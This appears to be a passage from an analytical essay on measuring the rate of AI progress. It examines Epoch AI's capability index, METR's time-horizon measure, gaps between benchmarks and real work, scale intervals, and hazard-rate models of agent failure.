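The formula gives each benchmark one fixed difficulty. If the answers to a benchmark leak into training data, later systems can score higher without being more capable, and the calculation will count the higher scores as progress. In the example with Hazel, Maple and Rowan, suppose leaked answers had made Hard one unit easier by the time Rowan took it. Rowan's true capability would be 4, but the calculated value would still be 5. Differences in testing conditions can cause the same kind of error. Many scores in the index come from outside sources that used different software and settings for different systems.

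The method also needs enough systems with informative scores on both old and new benchmarks. New benchmarks provide few such scores at first because nearly every system does badly on them. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason. Epoch AI repeats the whole calculation as results arrive, which can slightly change the capability estimates even of systems with no new scores, so the measured rate of progress for past years may also change.

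The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a system's ability. This has some support, because systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank systems, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These correlations are high partly because they compare systems released years apart.

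Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for abilities beyond the main one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between systems. The largest component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variation. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Systems that ranked high on it were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, hence the component's name, "Claudiness".

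Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. Systems may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for separate abilities. If there is one underlying ability, a kind of work that no benchmark covers should improve at a rate similar to the measured one, but if the abilities are separate, it will improve only when some developer works on it.

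Adding people to the scale makes the assumption harder to defend, because no single ordering of difficulty fits both people and AI systems. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. Researchers have extended the index to four abilities, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer-based tasks and older question-answering tests. They have also added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The best AI systems rank above every human group on science but still below the experts on puzzles.

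This version predicts scores left out of the calculation much better than a single scale does, but it needs more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores. To get one set of abilities, the researchers had to add assumptions, including that a new release in a model family usually improves on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. For now, the single scale is easier to estimate, but it can hide one ability improving much faster than another.

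Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software cannot show whether AI as a whole is improving faster in one field than in the other, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each system's capability from the benchmarks in one field. The resulting scores can show that a system is better at software than its general score suggests.

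### When a company picks the benchmarks

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI, with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results and ran the same kind of calculation on about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses the trend to help judge whether AI is speeding up its own development.

An internal collection can include tests that no outsider has. It can also include many similar tests, and the method doesn't correct for overlap between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. If a company had ten versions of the same coding test, the index could mainly measure that kind of coding. METR limits this problem by reducing the weight of tasks from large families.

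Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty. It kept the mix it already tracked, and acknowledges that this is itself a selection. To calculate its margins of error, it repeats the estimate 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Like a similar check by Ho and colleagues, this shows how much the result depends on particular benchmarks within the collection, but not how the result would change if someone else chose the collection.

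The choice of benchmarks can easily change the order of closely matched systems, and the public and internal versions of the scale can already rank them differently. In Epoch AI's public version, Claude Opus 5 scored 159, which The Decoder notes was just below Claude Fable 5 at 161. On the software benchmarks alone, the two tied at 161. In Anthropic's internal version, Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the highest the company had measured. Anthropic considers that score indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3, since the 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3. The public and internal scores are not directly comparable.

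A biased collection of benchmarks can still give an accurate rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that in most generations, Claude models did better on software than their general scores predicted. If that advantage stays the same size, a collection with many software tests raises every Claude model's score by a similar amount and barely changes the measured rate. Claude's disadvantage in mathematics, however, may be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps. If so, a collection with many mathematics tests would make Claude appear to improve faster. Outsiders would need to see the scores to tell whether a collection's bias affects the rate, and most of Anthropic's benchmarks are not public.

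Even a bigger collection of benchmarks can run out of hard tests. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's capability level called for, which made that model's score less certain. Combining benchmarks delays this problem, but someone still has to write harder ones.

### Breadth or a readable unit

The index covers a far wider range of subjects than METR's suite of software and research tasks. Its benchmarks include mathematics, science questions, games, video and writing, and Epoch AI can add a new benchmark without timing how long people take to complete it. Because the index combines about 40 benchmarks, a flaw in any one of them also has less effect on the result.

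The index has no unit that means something by itself. A time horizon of 40 hours describes tasks that take a person a working week, whereas a score of 155 gives only a system's position relative to others. Converting the score into hours relies on METR's tasks and human timings, so it inherits their errors. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, fitted METR's horizons to Anthropic's index almost perfectly and predicted a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not test the prediction with its task suite because the longest task at the time took 30 hours.

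Combining many benchmarks doesn't make the tests more realistic either, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If all 40 benchmarks leave out the same parts of real work, the index built from them leaves those parts out too.

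## When can a benchmark that leaves things out still give the right rate?

A benchmark that leaves out the awkward parts of a job is usually easier than the job, so it makes AI systems look more capable than they are. METR accepts that this may be true of its own tasks but argues that the trend can still be right, because an error that multiplies every system's horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast the horizon doubles.

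Kwa and colleagues list the main things the benchmark leaves out. Automatic marking leaves little room for judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Their environment mostly stays the same unless the system changes it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws partly on this list to argue that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

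One of the measure's developers wrote in a January 2026 METR note that the exact horizon of any particular system mattered less than the long-run slope and the date it implies for a one-month horizon.

### If the gap stays the same

Let $M$ be a system's measured horizon and $R$ its real horizon, meaning the human time of jobs in actual work that it completes half the time. The benchmark-to-use gap $g$ is the factor by which $M$ exceeds $R$, so

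$$R = \frac{M}{g}.$$

A system that manages four-hour tasks on the benchmark but only 24-minute jobs in actual work has a gap of 10. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 R = \log_2 M - \log_2 g.$$

On a logarithmic chart, the real line therefore runs $\log_2 g$ doublings below the measured one. If $g$ never changes, the two lines are parallel and both horizons double every $T$ months. Systems still reach any given length of real job $T \times \log_2 g$ months later than the chart suggests, because the measured horizon takes that long to grow by a factor of $g$.

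| Gap | Doublings behind | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

The tenfold case matches METR's 2025 statement that horizons wrong by a factor of 10 would change arrival dates by only around two years. Some critics accept the arithmetic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google for jobs that AI completes 80% of the time, but notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

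Errors in the rate affect a forecast much more than errors in the current level. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A month of work is about 167 hours, or eight doublings away, so AI would reach it in 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would add another 4.8 years. A forecaster can therefore tolerate a large gap between the measured and true horizons, as long as the ratio between them stays constant.

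METR's two success thresholds give a small example of a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but the doubling times were nearly the same, at 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon. On METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon lies $1.39/b$ doublings below the 50% horizon, where $b$ measures how quickly a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, so the ratio between the horizons stays constant if $b$ does. METR cautions against treating the two as fully independent estimates, because both come from the same fitted curve. Both thresholds also use the same set of tasks, so their agreement is no evidence that the gap between those tasks and actual work is constant.

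### If the gap changes

Suppose instead that the gap doubles every $G$ months. If $M_0$ and $g_0$ are the starting values, then after $t$ months

$$R(t) = \frac{M_0 \times 2^{t/T}}{g_0 \times 2^{t/G}} = \frac{M_0}{g_0} \times 2^{t(1/T - 1/G)},$$

and the real doubling time follows from

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{real}}} = \frac{1}{T} - \frac{1}{G}.$$

Each fraction is a number of doublings per month, so the formula subtracts the gap's rate from the measured horizon's. If the measured horizon doubles every four months and the gap doubles every eight, the real doubling time is eight months. If both double every four months, there is no real progress.

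In the next table, the measured horizon grows from 4 hours to 32 hours in a year. The gap starts at a factor of 10 in every row, so the real horizon starts at 24 minutes.

| What happens to the gap | Gap after a year | Real horizon after a year | Real doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 | 3.2 hours | 4 months |
| It doubles every 8 months | 28 | 68 minutes | 8 months |
| It doubles every 4 months | 80 | 24 minutes | no progress |
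| It halves in 12 months | 5 | 6.4 hours | 3 months |

METR's chart would look the same in all four cases. The fourth could happen if developers first trained their systems on neat, self-contained tasks and then worked on the weaknesses that users complained about.

Kwa and colleagues found a changing ratio when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software projects. For systems from 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. By the formula above, the ratio of the METR horizon to the SWE-bench Verified horizon must have halved about every 137 days. The ratio was 7.8 for Claude 3 Opus and only 0.8 for o1.

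Kwa and colleagues think the human times are probably the cause. SWE-bench Verified uses annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take someone who already knows the code a little. For the easiest group, labelled as under 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues used a typical time of 3.9 minutes, but contractors given four of these repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two repairs labelled as one to four hours, the contractors' times roughly matched the label. The estimates were therefore too short by a factor of about eight on the easy repairs and nearly right on the harder ones. This made weaker systems' horizons look too short, so the growth that followed looked too fast. Six repairs are a small sample, but they show how an error that depends on task length can change the measured rate.

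The gap doesn't have to be perfectly constant. If it doubles once in two years while the measured horizon doubles every four months, the real horizon doubles every 4.8 months, which is close enough for most purposes. METR's note makes a similar point about errors in human times. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so an error that doubles between the shortest tasks and the longest changes the long-run rate only slightly.

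Recent rates have much less protection. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon went from about three hours to 12, which is two doublings in six months. If an error in the times of long tasks accounted for one of those doublings, the real doubling time was six months instead of three. The note reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, raised the concern that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 because so few of the long tasks were timed on people.

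### Why acceleration is easier to establish than speed

The gap might also grow because the horizon gets longer. Lee expects that as AI models improve, complications such as changing goals and disagreement over whether a result is good will matter more. These usually come up much more in a three-week project than in a three-minute task.

A simple way to describe this is a power law,

$$R = k\,M^{\gamma},$$

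where $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma$ is 1, the gap is constant and $k$ is $1/g$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the measured horizon has to grow fourfold for the real horizon to double. Since $\log_2 R = \log_2 k + \gamma \log_2 M$, the real line has $\gamma$ times the slope of the measured one, and

$$T_{\text{real}} = \frac{T}{\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a measured doubling time of four months then means a real doubling time of eight months. The METR note gives a reason to expect something like this for the labour that AI saves. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to sort out.

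Anyone who doesn't know $\gamma$ doesn't know the real speed of progress. They may still be able to tell whether it has changed. If the measured doubling time falls from $T_1$ to $T_2$ after some date, the real slope ratio is

$$\frac{\gamma/T_2}{\gamma/T_1} = \frac{T_1}{T_2},$$

which is the same as the measured one, because $\gamma$ cancels. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year in early 2026. That is 1.6 doublings a year and then 3.3, a slope ratio of 2.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the real horizon grew only 1.7-fold a year and then 3.2-fold, but the number of doublings a year still rose by a factor of 2.1.

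So a claim that progress has sped up needs a weaker assumption than a claim about how fast progress is. The gap can grow with the horizon, as long as $\gamma$ is the same before and after the claimed speed-up. On a scale measured in points, such as the ECI, the equivalent condition is that a point represents the same amount of real progress in both periods.

Some of the most important claims about AI progress are ratios. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is also defined by a ratio. It is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

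The weaker assumption can fail too. If $\gamma$ drops from 1 to 0.5 just as the measured rate doubles, real progress hasn't sped up at all. The acceleration in Epoch AI's metrics seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers improve such models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI therefore warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar limit, since Rodriguez says it applies at least to the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure.

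The slope ratio also changes if the gap grows at a fixed pace regardless of how fast the horizon grows. Suppose the gap doubles every 14 months while the measured doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5. The real doubling time then falls from 14 months to 4.7, so real progress becomes three times as fast while measured progress becomes only twice as fast.

### If real work needs a skill that the benchmark omits

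So far, real capability has grown whenever the measured horizon grew faster than the gap. It might instead run into a limit. Suppose that research projects require both the technical skills on the benchmark and the judgement to choose a worthwhile experiment, which the benchmark omits. If $S$ is the length of project that a system's judgement can support, then roughly

$$R = \min\left(\frac{M}{g},\, S\right),$$

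meaning whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose $g$ is 1 and $S$ stays at two hours. As the measured horizon grows from 30 minutes to one hour and then to two, the real horizon matches it exactly. The measured horizon then continues to 4, 8 and 16 hours at the same pace, while the real horizon stays at two. Past agreement between a benchmark and actual work therefore doesn't guarantee future agreement, and the benchmark's own chart wouldn't show when the two diverged.

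If judgement improves slowly, real progress has the same doubling time as $S$, which the benchmark doesn't measure. If developers suddenly solve the problem when the measured horizon is 16 hours, the real horizon could jump from two hours to 16. The measured rate would then have been much too high before the jump and much too low during it.

The same limit applies to success rates. A system might do the technical part of a job correctly 95% of the time but choose the right approach only 40% of the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds 38% of the time. Perfect technical skill would raise that only to 40%, so better technical skill alone would never get the system to 50% on such jobs. People can supply the missing judgement, but their time then becomes the limit. If they still have to do a quarter of the work, the job can go at most four times as fast.

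*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects to METR's measure because software engineering includes everything from making a web page to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper says it is unclear how much we can infer about progress towards the second kind of work from progress on the first.

Judgement is a plausible candidate for the missing skill. In one task in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were therefore weak at the task, but one round of testing can't show whether they are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that agents inside the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A bottleneck in one kind of work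 could therefore leave others unaffected.

### What has to hold

A benchmark's doubling time can be trusted as the doubling time of real capability if four assumptions hold:

- The gap is stable. Whatever makes actual work harder than the benchmark reduces the horizons of old and new systems by about the same factor.
- The instrument is stable. The tasks, human times and testing conditions remain comparable from one system to the next. ErnestScribbler, whose changes to the human times barely moved the doubling time, could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest human times too short and so understate recent growth.
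- The unit is stable. A doubling of the horizon represents the same advance anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- There is no bottleneck. Real work doesn't depend on an omitted skill that improves more slowly than the skills on the benchmark.

Errors could in principle cancel, for example if the gap grew while the human times for long tasks were underestimated. But nobody could know that they had cancelled without separate evidence about each error.

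### How to tell whether the gap is constant

Critics reply that no reanalysis of METR's data can show that the gap is constant, because the measured horizon contains no information about jobs outside the test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that AI may be improving more slowly at real-world tasks, as well as being worse at them. It draws an analogy with Wright's law, which says that products become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience of making them. If AI also improves through repeated practice, work that takes months to finish and judge would offer fewer chances to learn than a coding problem that a program can mark in seconds.

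Naam goes further and says the gap is already growing. His estimates of 33 and 41 can't establish this by themselves, because a single measurement gives only the size of the gap. Testing whether the gap is constant requires real horizons from several dates, all measured the same way, and benchmark horizons for the same systems.

Suppose the measured horizon doubles every four months. If the ratio of the measured horizon to the real one stays constant, the real horizon will grow 3.4-fold over seven months. If that ratio doubles every eight months, the real horizon will grow 1.8-fold, and if it doubles every four months, the real horizon won't grow at all. These predictions can be tested with data like OpenAI's published estimates of agents' success rates on research tasks of different lengths from March to October 2026.

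Seven months is a short time for such a test. METR's note puts the usual margin of error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. A gap that doubles every eight months would grow only 1.8-fold in seven months, so it could easily go undetected, but it would grow eightfold in two years.

The mix of jobs also has to stay the same. As agents improve, people may give them harder or vaguer jobs of the same nominal length, which would lower the success rate even if the gap on each job hadn't changed. The clearest evidence against a constant gap would be if the horizon on real jobs repeatedly grew by a smaller factor than the benchmark horizon, while the mix of jobs and the standards for timing and judging them stayed fixed.

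## Does one step on the scale mean the same everywhere?

A rate of progress is an amount of progress divided by time, so measuring it requires a unit of progress that stays the same size. For AI, the dates are easy to find, but it is less clear that a doubling of the time horizon, or a gain of ten points on the ECI, represents as much progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so we can say that ten minutes is twice as long as five. We can't say that 10°C is twice as hot as 5°C, because 0°C is not a true zero.

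Suppose the best AI systems of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the systems in the same order but makes progress seem to speed up. Someone who knows only the order has no reason to prefer either set of scores, and so can't say whether progress was steady.

### What the common scales measure

Critics argue that AI capability has no good interval scale, meaning one on which equal steps represent equal differences in capability. If they are right, AI progress has no definite speed either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes part of this argument, objecting to the practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and then looking for speed-ups and turning points. The objection applies to all the common measures, for different reasons.

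Raw scores count correct answers on a ratio scale, but equal gains in correct answers are not necessarily equal gains in ability. The step from 98% to 99.9% may be the only one that matters for an automatic braking system, while the step from 0% to 2% may matter more than all the others combined for a system that proposes new drugs.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have more consistent steps. They use the logistic curve to turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning, so a 400-point lead always means odds of 10 to 1. Developers can rate AI systems this way by comparing their answers to the same questions. The method works well in chess, where being good is more or less the same as winning, but most other work isn't like that. A system that beats another in 99 coding contests out of 100 might write code that is only slightly better each time.

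Equal steps on the ECI depend on the assumed shape of the curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. The straight-line formula that Ho and colleagues also tried would make the second rise only two-thirds as large as the first, and it fitted their whole dataset just as well. The critics concede that using a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same. They worry more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. If the curves for harder and easier benchmarks differ in shape, steady progress can look like acceleration, or the reverse.

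Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and a fixed size, but treating minutes as units of ability leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

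The critics argue that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A small increase in difficulty may double the time a person needs, and a small increase in skill may halve it. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers on the same repairs, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as capable. If the critics are right, an exponentially growing time horizon means ability is growing linearly.

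### Hours as a unit in their own right

Human time can be worth measuring even if it is a poor measure of difficulty. An hour of a programmer's work has a price, and a manager deciding what to hand over to an AI system wants to know how long a piece of work it can take on. A claim that the horizon has doubled is then a claim about hours, and it can be true even if the system is not twice as able in any deeper sense. Ord (2025) argues in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that human time measures very different tasks in the same unit, and that the resulting trend is clear enough to suggest that the measure captures something real.

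Another reply is that useful measurement often comes before a theory of the thing measured. People used thermometers long before physicists could say what temperature was. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed somewhat between their fixed points, because the two liquids expand a little differently, but they were still useful. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI measures disagree by much more. The ECI rises in roughly a straight line, while the horizon in hours grows exponentially.

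These replies defend forecasts about hours better than they defend claims about ability. Anyone who reads METR's straight line as steady improvement in AI must also assume that each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty, an assumption that can be checked.

### How difficulty rises with human time

Nguyen and Fithian checked it using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which they allowed to rise or stay level but not to fall:

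$$\log\left(\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}\right) = a_j - b\,f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is system $j$'s chance of success on a task of human time $t$, and $a_j$ is its ability. The curve $f$ converts human time into difficulty. All 26 systems share the same $f$ and slope $b$. METR had tried splines before without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each system.

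Their second model uses item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of the value that $f$ predicts from human time, an adjustment for the task's family and an adjustment for the task itself. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to have the same result. If runs were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happened 83% of the time, so a sixth run on the same task adds much less information than a run on a new one.

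A more flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation, which tests a model on data it was not fitted to. They split the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this so that each group was held out once. Splitting by family kept near-copies of a task from appearing in both the fitting data and the test data. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks.

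The baseline was the straight-line formula with one shared slope, which had beaten METR's original formula on 11 of the 12 scores. Both new models beat this baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the three methods gave nearly the same success curves.

The new models did better because difficulty hardly rises across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty stays close to METR's straight line. So a typical 25-minute task in the suite was barely harder for an AI system than a typical 3-minute one.

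Suppose, to use invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time outside the flat stretch, but by only 0.1 units inside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings, so the two steps are the same height on a logarithmic chart. But ability must rise by only 0.33 units for the first step, which is inside the flat stretch, and by 3.3 units for the second. If ability rises by 3.3 units a year, the horizon takes about five weeks to go from 3 minutes to 30 and then a year to reach 5 hours.

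The critics' objection about intervals applies less to this finding than to most, because two equally hard tasks stay equally hard however one stretches the scale of difficulty. The objection applies more to the near-straight parts of the curve, which are straight only when difficulty is measured in log-odds.

Human time is also only a rough guide to a task's difficulty, whatever the task's length. Moss (2026) fitted an item response model to METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was about 23. Moss assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time and saw little sign of a bend, but a flat stretch is easy to miss with so much scatter.

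### What this does to a straight trend

The best systems crossed most of the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4's measured horizon was 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was 40 minutes. If their true horizons grew at a steady rate, the chart would show a straight line even though their ability must have grown unusually slowly across that stretch and faster afterwards.

METR's published horizons don't have this problem, because METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat stretch and so smooths out the jump in horizon that should occur there. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities $a_j$ from their second model and laid them over METR's chart. The two sets of points were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$), and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to the corrected ones. The chart therefore seems to track ability quite closely but to give the wrong number of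 minutes for some systems. Several corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

So the trend still holds as a trend in ability, measured in log-odds of success on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian dispute the idea that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans means the same thing, but not the exponential growth on METR's chart, which they describe as entirely empirical.

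Their warning matters more for the future. The longest task in their data takes 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect longer tasks to continue the straight line. If difficulty barely rises between, for example, one week and two months, a small gain in ability would make the horizon rise sharply. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, the horizon could stall even while systems kept improving. Adding longer tasks to the suite won't settle this unless someone also checks how hard those tasks are for the time they take humans.

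### When the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates

The size of a step can also depend on the success rate that a user demands. With $\text{logit}(q)$ standing for the log-odds $\log(q/(1-q))$, METR's formula gives, for the horizon $h_q$ at success rate $q$,

$$\text{logit}(q) = a - b\,\log_2(h_q).$$

Since $a = b\,\log_2(h_{50})$, this rearranges to

$$h_q = h_{50} \times 2^{-\text{logit}(q)/b}.$$

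For 80%, $\text{logit}(q)$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The 50% and 80% horizons therefore have the same doubling time only if $b$ stays the same across systems. If newer systems have a smaller $b$, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

In the most striking case, Claude Opus 4.5, METR first measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

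| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 289 minutes | 3.9 months |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.6 months |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.25 | 0.09 | |
| Slope $b$ implied by the two horizons | 0.70 | 0.41 | |

A forecaster using only these two systems would get a doubling time of about four months or nearly eleven, depending on the success rate chosen. The fitted curves also imply that the older system was better at tasks shorter than about seven minutes, which is hard to believe.

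Much of this is probably noise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports an experiment that counted every Opus 4.6 run on a task of under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Even a few failures on tasks that should be trivial force the logistic curve to slope gently, so it reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

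Until March 2026, METR's calculation also contained an error that made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong systems, the error raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon, so it probably accounts for some of the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons.

METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Giving all systems the same slope worked best, which suggests that most of the differences in $b$ between systems aren't worth estimating. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% doubling times are equal by construction. The close agreement that Kwa and colleagues found between them shows that $b$ had no strong trend up to early 2025, but it can't show that systems are becoming reliable as fast as they are becoming capable.

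There is also some doubt about what an 80% horizon should mean. Moss distinguishes between succeeding 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length and succeeding 80% of the time on a task picked at random. Very hard tasks lower the second figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve already comes close to the random-task version, and a statistician who works with them got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading systems. Moss found that the choice of definition moved the whole trend up or down but did not change its slope, so it casts much more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their rate of growth.

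### Ord's half-life

Under a simple theory, each doubling would mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The rate would be constant if long tasks were chains of small steps and failing any one step ruined the whole task.

Success then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

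$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the horizon always means halving the hazard rate, whether the horizon goes from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 days to 6. That would answer the critics, at least for tasks like METR's.

The model also fixes the relation between success rates. Setting $p(t)$ to $q$ and taking logarithms gives

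$$\frac{h_q}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5},$$

which for 80% is $0.223/0.693$, or 0.32. The ratio contains nothing specific to the agent, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon and all success rates should share one doubling time.

Measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower than Ord's model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the prediction that Ord put the difference down to noise. But Kwa and colleagues measured ratios of 0.17 to 0.25 across systems. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes.

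In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter $k$. The hazard rate is constant when $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Every AI system had a $k$ below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had a $k$ of about 0.37. With $k$ at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the measured ratios. Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord, because its $k$ was similar to that of other systems even though the gap between its horizons was unusual.

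Ord noted in his original paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same kind of falling curve, so the curve doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its hazard rate is constant within each task, but across all of them its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

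In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that one cannot tell the two explanations apart from METR's success curves alone, then tries to do so using repeated runs. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on the same one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. This holds even when some tasks are much harder than others. If the rate falls during a task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be rarer than one success on a two-hour task.

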